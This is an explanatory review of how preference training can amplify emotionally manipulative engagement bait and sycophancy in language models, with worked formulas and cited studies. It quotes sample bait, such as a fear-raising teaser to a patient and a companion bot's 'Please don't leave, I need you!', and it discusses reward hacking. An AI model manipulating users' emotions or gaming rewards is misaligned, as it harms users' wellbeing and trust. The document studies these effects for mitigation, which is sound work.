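# Training language models to resist producing emotionally optimized engagement bait

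## What emotional engagement bait is and how preference training works

Engagement bait is text written to provoke a reaction, a click or another message, beyond what serves the reader. Emotional engagement bait does this by stirring fear, guilt, anger, pride or curiosity. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce it because they learn from human text that contains plenty of it. Developers then tune the models on signals of human approval, such as which of two answers a rater preferred, whether a user clicked the thumbs-up, or how long a conversation lasted. This tuning, called preference optimization, trains a model to produce responses that people rate higher, and it is much of the reason chatbots are pleasant to use. But if people tend to approve of text that stirs their emotions, preference optimization can also teach the model to write emotionally manipulative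 text.

### One question and three answers

Suppose a woman had a needle biopsy on Monday and expects the result on Friday. On Wednesday evening she asks a chatbot what the procedure actually involves. A flat answer might run like this:

> The doctor numbs the skin and takes a few thin cores of tissue with a hollow needle. The laboratory preserves the tissue, sets it in wax, slices and stains it, and a pathologist examines the slices under a microscope. Results usually take several days.

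Nothing is wrong with that. A warmer answer could give the same facts and go on:

> Waiting for a result like this is hard for most people. If the laboratory needs extra stains, the result can take a few days longer, so a late call does not by itself mean bad news. Your clinic can tell you when to expect the result.

And a baiting answer could give the same facts and then end this way:

> You must be terrified, and honestly, those few slices could change everything. There is one detail in how laboratories report these results that most patients discover too late. Want me to tell you what it is?

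The warm answer and the baiting answer both go beyond the question and talk about how the woman may feel, so software that only counted emotional words would rate them as similar. If the added sentences were deleted, she would lose some sympathy and a useful fact about delays from the warm answer, but only a reason to write back from the baiting one. The baiting answer uses a teaser ending, which is a closing line that withholds or hints at information so that the user sends another message. The hint is empty unless the detail matters, in which case the answer should have included it. The added fear has a similar fault, because nothing she wrote and nothing about the procedure justifies more fear than she already had.

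Fear is sometimes appropriate. If she had mentioned a fever and redness spreading around the wound, a good answer would have alarmed her a little and told her to see a doctor that night. Fitting emotional tone means expressing emotion of a kind and strength that suit the person's situation and request.

### Where the term comes from, and its neighbours

Facebook gave engagement bait a working definition in December 2017, though the term was already in use. In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Silverman and Huang (2017) announced that the company would show fewer people the posts that "goad them into interacting with likes, shares, comments", such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" These posts exploited Facebook's ranking algorithm, which gave wider reach to posts with more interaction. The fact-checking site Snopes (2017) listed some of the types Facebook had identified, including "vote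 baiting", which uses the reaction buttons as an informal poll, and "share baiting", which offers a contest or other inducement in return for a share.

Facebook's policy exempted posts in which people asked for help, advice or recommendations, such as a missing-child report or a request for travel tips. Those posts invite interaction as openly as the Aries post does, so the policy depended on what the interaction was for. The same distinction applies in a chat. A question about which kind of biopsy the woman had invites another message, but the model can't answer her well without that information.

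Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activating it is, from calm to agitated. *There is no happiness in positive affect* discusses a model in which each mood or emotion is a combination of the two. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives examples: excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low, anxiety is unpleasant and high, and sadness is unpleasant and low. The baiting answer pushes the reader towards anxiety, while the warm one tries to lower arousal without pretending that the wait is pleasant. High arousal doesn't reliably identify bait, though. Congratulations on a newborn are high in arousal but appropriate, and a quiet "I'd be so lonely without you" can keep a person in the conversation for an hour.

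Sycophancy, a related fault, means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Many people use the word only for flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, also uses it for "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described the opposite behaviour. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, its classifier checks whether the model will push back, hold its position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit and speak frankly. Some responses are both sycophancy and bait, such as calling a mediocre poem astonishing so that its author keeps chatting. Agreeing unemotionally with someone's wrong arithmetic is only sycophancy, while the baiting biopsy answer is only bait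 because it pleases nobody.

Flattery, outrage, guilt and curiosity hooks are all forms of bait, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design patterns in language models, lists excessive flattery separately from "interaction padding" (overlong answers or too many follow-up questions). The mix also changes with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used an LLM judge, a language model instructed to classify another model's text, on conversations about public policy. The most common manipulative cues in those conversations were appeals to fear, "othering and maligning", and appeals to guilt. They appeared in 8.8% of responses even when the experimenters did not explicitly steer the model, though their connection with actual changes of belief was mixed.

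Some forms of engagement bait prolong a conversation much more than others. In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 adults chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot replied with either a plain, friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. After the plain goodbye, people sent 0.23 further messages on average. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they sent 0.93. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", a teaser with no emotional words, they sent 3.60, the most of any reply. Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, because people stayed to object. Guilt explained none of the increase, but De Freitas and colleagues had doubted from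 the start that one short chat would create enough closeness for guilt to have an effect.

### When emotional influence becomes manipulation

Some bait, like the Aries post, is annoying but deceives nobody. Affective manipulation is more serious. It means influencing someone through emotion in a way that bypasses their judgment or works against their interests. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their accounts under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

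One account says that manipulation bypasses reason, usually through hidden influence. This fits subliminal advertising better than a guilt trip, which the target normally notices. Widening the account to any non-rational influence would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, which work on feeling but which few people would call manipulative. A second account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. This account fits the biopsy case best. A third treats manipulation as pressure, such as nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, which make it unpleasant to say no. The bot that pleads with a departing user is an example. Many philosophers accept that manipulation comes in more than one of these kinds.

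The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, proposes that manipulators are negligent in that they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. A training process that rewards whatever gets a reply looks rather like this. But Klenk's view still requires a mindset of some sort, and it is unclear whether the model or its developer would have it.

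*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Training creates an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise the system's reward. To find such an incentive, one can diagram the training set-up and check whether a path leads from the model's output, through a change in the person, to the reward. If the chatbot is rewarded for long conversations, such a path runs from the teaser through the woman's worry to her next message. If the reward comes only from a physician who checks the facts, the path no longer includes her worry, but it still includes the physician's own impressions. This test doesn't require a theory of the model's mind. Finding a path doesn't prove manipulation, because training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded. A model can also copy manipulative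 lines from novels and websites without any incentive.

Intent is hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this makes no claim about minds or moral status. They find no agreed way to measure intent in this sense, but researchers can still ask whether the behaviour is systematic and whether it adapts. One approach they discuss is to change the effect that an action has on the world and observe whether the system changes its behaviour. If a model writes teasers where they have earned replies and drops them where they have not, the teasers are not accidental, even if one doubts that machines have intentions.

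Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but asking encourages them to say they noticed something. Assessing harm requires comparing how she fared with how she would otherwise have fared, and choosing that comparison involves value judgments. In the biopsy case, a decent comparison is whether people who read the baiting answer are more anxious the next day than people who read the warm one. Researchers can therefore apply incentive, covertness and harm to a model without first settling whether it has intentions, and they can apply intent in the reduced form of systematic, adaptive behaviour.

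The EU's AI Act also doesn't require proof of intent. It bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission explains that the ban covers systems that manipulate without any human intending it, including systems that learned to do so because manipulation can "game" training on human feedback. However, the ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, which will rarely be true of a teaser ending.

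### How preference training works

Human feedback can be gamed because of how training turns opinions into numbers. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, a set of example answers. The developer takes a prompt, such as the biopsy question, and has the model write two answers. A rater picks the better one or, in some projects, can declare a tie, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The training data includes the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

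Many such choices together train a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval. It is typically a small network on top of a language model, and it gives every answer a single number, the reward. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

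$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

With equal rewards, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. So if 73 raters in 100 prefer the warm biopsy answer to the flat one, the reward model should learn a gap of about 1. It should learn the same gap if 73 in 100 had preferred the baiting answer to the flat one, because the formula doesn't account for why raters prefer an answer.

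To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its internal settings $\phi$ so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. In symbols, with $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

which is the average of a penalty that grows as the loser's reward climbs above the winner's.

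Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no brake, the model would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the tuned model's outputs close to those of the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states the goal in its usual form:

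$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximize its reward minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. If the starting model already writes occasional teasers, the penalty for writing more of them is fairly small. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose, and bait that wins over a rater would be an example.

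This goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal tuned model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Because of this exponential growth, a mild preference for emotional wording among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

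The solution also opens a shortcut, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives in a few lines. Turn the equation round, and the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can apply to the language model $\pi_\theta$ directly, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable settings:

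$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the winning answer over the losing one, measuring each against the starting model, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the same comparisons that would train a reward model, so it learns the same preferences, including any for bait. The developer has no separate reward model to test on answers with and without a teaser, but can instead use the log of the ratio between the trained and starting models' probabilities for each answer. The paper *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimizing a reward shows up under this method.

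Much of what this training changes is tone. An appendix to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that people underrate RLHF when they see it as "just style", because style is crucial to the experience of using a model. The same methods can teach a model the warm biopsy answer or the baiting one, depending on the training signals.

### What the approval signals leave out

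Large developers combine several signals. OpenAI says it weighs correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and that the relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Each signal of approval is a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for the intended benefit.

An expert who compares two biopsy answers can check the facts and, with suitable instructions, mark down the teaser. But the expert is not waiting for a result and never learns how the woman slept. Tone can also influence experts. Carroll and colleagues mention that models may sound confident when they are wrong because an authoritative voice wins approval from the people who label the answers.

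A thumbs-up is valuable because it comes directly from the user. But most people don't click, and those who do are rating one answer at one moment, with no alternative beside it. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. After the GPT-4o update, however, the company concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

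Emoji reactions, such as hearts and laughing faces, give developers a little more information about what the reader felt. But people probably react more often to messages that moved them than to ones that simply told them what they needed, so tuning a model on reactions rewards it for stirring emotion. An angry face is also ambiguous, since the reader may be angry at the news or at the bot that delivered it. OpenAI does not name emoji reactions among its signals, and outsiders can't easily judge how much weight they carry in the training of large chatbots.

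Conversation length is easy to collect because users don't have to click anything, but it is also easy to misread. In the goodbye experiment, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative goodbye, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Judged by message count, all of those exchanges would be successes.

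Counting return visits measures a longer-term response, so it can detect answers that people like at first and resent later. But it doesn't distinguish people who come back because the chatbot helped from people who come back because they are worried, lonely or in the habit. It can also count a helpful answer as a failure. If the warm answer settled the woman's question, she may not open the app again for a month, and she would be counted as a lost user. Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem with recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for a feed. They point out that platforms became interested in long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, but a system that optimizes over a longer period has more room to change its users slowly, in ways that are harder to detect.

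## Theory: when training on approval amplifies emotional language

We can use the formula for the optimal tuned model to calculate how much training amplifies raters' slight preference for emotional answers, and what would reverse the effect.

### How a mild preference grows

The formula takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the goal is to find the distribution of answers $\pi$ with the highest expected reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Let $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of the reward, and the goal becomes

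$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

An answer is heated if it is high in emotional arousal. Suppose the starting model gives a heated answer to the biopsy question 20% of the time and a calm one 80% of the time, and raters prefer the heated answer to the calm one in 60% of comparisons. For simplicity, suppose all heated answers earn one reward and all calm answers another. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

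With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the weight of heated answers by 1.5, from 0.2 to 0.3. Calm answers keep their weight of 0.8, so the heated share is $0.3/1.1$, or about 27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the heated share is about 94%. The tuned model then gives the calm answer only about 6% of the time, although four in ten raters prefer it.

### Which traits grow

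Real answers differ in many ways at once, and raters respond to all of them together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a rule that covers any trait one can score, including emotional arousal. If $g(y)$ is the amount of the trait in answer $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)$$

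A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high when the other is low. $Z$ is always positive, so the trait grows exactly when the covariance is positive. In the biopsy example, with the calm reward set to zero, the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.08$. Dividing by $Z = 1.1$ gives 0.073, which is the rise from 20% to 27%. When $\beta$ is large, the change is roughly $1/\beta$ times the covariance between the trait and the reward itself. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether the trait grows.

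The covariance is taken over the model's own answers. Raters might enjoy heated prose, but if this model's heated answers tend to leave out facts about the biopsy, raters may score them lower, and heat will then decline. Heat can also rise when no rater likes it, if the heated answers are better in some other way.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this second possibility. They use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that one can read off the text, the change in one training step is

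$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in an answer and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is over the current model's answers. Unlike the formula for $\pi^*$, the equation doesn't assume that training reaches the optimum.

To test the equation, Soubki and Tan's team trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models learned to follow almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. Training had reinforced following hints because it went along with correct answers, so a developer who watched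 only the reward would have missed it. The covariances, summed over 100 training steps, matched the measured change to within 0.033.

The equation accounts for changes only after they happen, since it requires the model's probabilities before and after each step. Soubki and colleagues did not study emotion, but the same arithmetic would apply if a chatbot's most detailed answers were also its most heated. Rewarding detail would then raise the emotional arousal of its answers.

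### From raters' choices to a biased reward

In preference optimization, the covariance comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues analyze this for sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreement with a false belief that the user's message states or implies. They assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data as well as possible, and training that reaches the exact optimum. These assumptions remove ordinary errors, so any remaining bias comes from the preferences themselves.

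Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. The raters' bias is the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over the pairs of this kind that the starting model would produce. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters exactly, this bias equals the gap in mean reward, and when it is positive, a small amount of training makes the model more sycophantic. If the formula fits badly, the bias can be positive while the gap is negative, so the theorem then requires the bias to exceed the error of fit.

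Heated answers can win most comparisons with a calm answer and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten heated answers beat a calm one 70% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so overwrought that they win only once in 5,000 comparisons. Heated answers then win 63% of the time overall, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so very light training would make the model slightly calmer. Ordinary training would make it more heated. At $\beta = 1$, the heated share rises from 20% to 34% because the model drops the overwrought answers and writes more of the other heated ones.

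Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement: an agreeing answer can feel more supportive, and raters may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They don't test this conjecture, but it would apply to thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users, who rate answers to their own prompts.

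They tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each question they generated 64 answers under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest.

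The direction of the gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall under best-of-N, a method in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, so if every heated biopsy answer scored even slightly higher than every calm one, choosing the best of 16 would raise the share of heated answers from 20% to 97%.

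Extending the results on sycophancy to emotional arousal is partly an inference. The theorems about training hold for any trait, and the argument about raters' log-odds works for any division of answers into two groups. However, the experiments concern agreement on factual questions, so the 30–40% figure doesn't measure how often reward models favour emotional language, which depends on measured rater preferences. Shapira and colleagues also note that they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment, so some of the apparent reward for agreement may be a reward for an encouraging style. If so, the figure would be weaker evidence about agreement and more relevant to emotional language, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Sycophancy is also easier to define because factual questions have right answers, while there is no similar standard for how alarmed a worried patient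 should be.

### The smallest correction that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues next ask how to stop the increase while losing as little as possible of what preference training teaches. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the unwanted trait and 0 if it doesn't. They require that the trait be no more common than in the starting model. Among all models that satisfy this requirement, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one, and ordinary training reaches it if the developer replaces the reward with

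$$r_{\text{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the starting model's answers that have the trait, and $m_0$ is the same average over those that lack it. (In the original paper, $\beta$ stands for the inverse of the quantity that has that name here.)

The proof starts from the ordinary tuned model $\pi^*$ and multiplies the probability of every answer with the trait by the same factor, $e^{-\eta}$, choosing $\eta$ so that the trait returns to its starting frequency. Call the result $\pi_\eta$. For any other model $\pi$,

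$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta\,\|\,\pi^*) + \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]\big)$$

If $\pi$ meets the requirement, it shows the trait no more often than $\pi_\eta$ does, so the last term cannot be negative and $\pi$ is at least as far from $\pi^*$ as $\pi_\eta$ is. Setting $\lambda = \beta\eta$ turns the multiplication into a penalty on the reward.

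In the biopsy example, the penalty is $\ln 1.5$, which equals the reward gap, so heated answers return to 20% for any $\beta$. The correction doesn't change the ranking within each group. If raters prefer calm answers that explain the delay to calm answers that don't, the model still learns that preference.

The correction only keeps the trait at its starting level, so a model that writes bait in a fifth of its answers before training will still do so afterward. It also requires a detector for $A$ that stays reliable while the model is trained against it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, and that training may exploit its errors. They did not train a model with the correction, and they say that this part of their work "remains theoretical", though others have reduced sycophancy with practical penalties of this general form.

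They also apply the penalty only to prompts that contain a false belief, because agreeing with a true one is not a mistake. A penalty on emotion would need a similar restriction. Without it, training would discourage alarm about the biopsy patient's fever and spreading redness as much as alarm about her ordinary wait.

### Whether prohibitions avoid the problem

Some researchers would stop using preferences as the main training signal. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on positive preferences. Which answer is better depends on the person, the purpose and many interacting qualities, but a choice between two answers records only a single bit. Simple surface features that correlate with quality, such as agreement, are still detectable in these choices, so the model learns them.

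Cheng argues that prohibitions are different because each one either applies or doesn't, and one can check it without knowing everything else that people value. Prohibitions also accumulate, because adding one never allows an answer that an earlier one excluded. Cheng claims that after enough of them, the remaining answers are roughly acceptable. The paper reports no new experiments but cites existing methods that learn only from negative examples, including one that matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It also cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles that Cheng describes as mostly negative.

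The correction result supports part of this argument. Shapira and colleagues find that biased raters produce a biased reward even assuming unlimited data, so Cheng is right that more comparisons of the same kind won't help. The information that an agreeing answer is wrong has to come from outside the comparisons. The penalty supplies that information and works much like a prohibition.

But "structural" is too strong a word. The pairwise comparison format doesn't force raters to favour agreement, and the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. When they do favour agreement, adding one term in theory stops the growth and leaves the rest of the preference signal in place.

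Banning one form of bait does little if the reward still favors other forms. Suppose the 20% of biopsy answers that are heated are split evenly between guilt and fear, with the same reward for both. At $\beta = 0.1$, training without a ban raises the heated share to 94%. A perfect ban on guilt lowers that only to 88%, because most of the probability that would have gone to answers using guilt goes to answers using fear instead. A developer would therefore have to find and ban nearly every rewarded form of bait.

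Cheng's convergence claim also concerns only what to exclude. The flat biopsy answer breaks no rule, and neither would an answer too brief to be useful. Many faults of tone are not discrete either, since a frightening sentence can be inappropriate before a fever develops and appropriate afterward. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and appropriate tone "may resist negative specification" and would keep preference learning for them. The argument therefore applies better to teaser endings than to excess emotion, because readers can often check whether a last line withholds something the answer should have included.

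### When engagement and benefit come apart

Comparisons at least require a person to judge. Clicks and conversation length record only what people do, and people often do things they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person with both an impulsive and a reflective side. The platform in the model is designed only to benefit its users, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

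The person consumes items, such as posts or videos, one after another. While she is still interested, each item is worth $v$ to her on average and costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After each item she stays interested with probability $q$, so the useful part of the visit lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then she would like to leave, but each item has a probability $p$ of triggering an impulse to take one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ "moreishness", as with potato chips. The extra items give her nothing and still cost $W$ each. Her expected benefit and the expected length of her visit are

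$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and she visits only if the expected benefit is not negative. With $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the formulas give the following values:

| Moreishness $p$ | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

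As moreishness rises, a user's visits get longer and look better to the platform. They are longest at the point where they have become worthless to her, and beyond that point she abruptly quits.

Moreishness isn't always bad. If the more compelling items are also more valuable, visit length and benefit can both rise for a while before they diverge. Engagement can also mislead even when impulse plays no role, if content takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform can't determine this from visit length alone, but surveys can help. If people report less satisfaction after longer visits, the platform should rely less on engagement.

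Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about feeds, but their model carries over to chatbots fairly naturally. A teaser ending would raise $p$, and a padded answer would lengthen the conversation while lowering the value of each message. Emotional language would matter only to the extent that it triggers the impulse to continue. In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest after the teaser with no emotional words, so a model trained on conversation length might learn hooks that contain no emotional language.

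In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to infer how much people benefit by using a different signal, when they return. In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits. The part of this increase due to impulse fades quickly, while the part due to real benefit fades slowly. They prove that one can separate the two parts with enough data if the parts fade at different rates, the recommended items vary enough, and what a person sees does not depend on when she visited before.

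In simulations, the method recovered the hidden preferences and chose items with the highest possible benefit. Choosing items for engagement gave about half of that benefit when impulse and benefit were even slightly opposed. But Agarwal and colleagues generated the data from their own model, so the simulations show that the method works if the assumptions hold. Those assumptions look doubtful for chatbots, because a conversation often continues an earlier one. A frightened patient may return for weeks because she is still worried, and the method would count those returns as a sign of lasting benefit.

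### What would make emotional arousal fall

By the same formulas, training can also reduce emotional language. If raters preferred the calm biopsy answer 60% to 40%, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would cut the heated share from 20% to about 0.4%. If raters preferred the heated answer by the same margin, penalizing it by twice the original reward gap would give the same result. Arousal could also fall as a side effect, for example if expert raters cared only about accuracy and the model's calm answers were more accurate. Training could not amplify heated answers if the starting model never wrote them, but it could still amplify rare ones. With raters who prefer heat 60% to 40%, a starting share of 1% becomes 37% at $\beta = 0.1$.

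Stronger training can even make heated answers less common instead of more common. Suppose every heated answer has a reward of 1, most calm answers have a reward of 0, and one calm answer in twenty has a reward of 3. Heated answers have the higher average reward, and at $\beta = 1$ their share rises from 20% to 26%. With stronger training, at $\beta = 0.2$, their share falls below 0.1%, because the calm answers with a reward of 3 make up nearly all of the output.

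Raters' preferences may also differ in direction between prompts. If raters prefer heated answers 60% to 40% on half of the prompts and calm answers by the same margin on the other half, they have no preference overall. Yet if 20% of answers are heated before training and $\beta = 0.1$, the average heated share still rises to 47%, because it can rise by up to 80 percentage points on the first half but fall by at most 20 on the second.

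## Evidence from headlines, social feeds and recommender systems

By the covariance rule, selecting text for a reward makes the text more emotional only if emotional text tends to earn more of that reward. Researchers can check whether it does, because news sites and social networks have selected human-written text by clicks, shares and reactions for well over a decade. The results differ a good deal between clicking, sharing and replying.

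### Headlines and private clicks

The largest set of experiments comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines, 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, so differences between stories could not explain the results.

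In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views. Other differences in wording could matter far more. In one test, two headlines each contained one negative word, but the one ending "But It Still Crushed Me" drew clicks from 1.10% of viewers, while the one promising something "Incredibly Troubling" drew 0.66%. Still, strong selection can turn a small average advantage into a large one, as it did with the 60–40 preference in the biopsy example.

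Robertson and colleagues found that fear words slightly reduced clicks, sadness words slightly increased them, and anger words had no clear effect. They had expected anger and fear words, which are both high in arousal, to attract clicks. Moral language also reduced clicks, and this effect was larger than the increase from negative words.

Upworthy's other speciality was the curiosity-gap headline, which hints at a story instead of summarizing it. In one early success, a video first titled "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after the site renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". But such headlines don't reliably outperform plain summaries. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier comparisons of the two. The curiosity headlines did significantly better in two and significantly worse in three, with no clear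 difference in the other four.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the amount of missing information was the reason. In laboratory studies, people are most curious about a trivia answer when they are about half sure of it, and less curious when they have no idea or already know it. To look for a similar pattern in headlines, the researchers scored each one for concreteness by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, and names of people, places and organizations automatically score 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of whole headlines.

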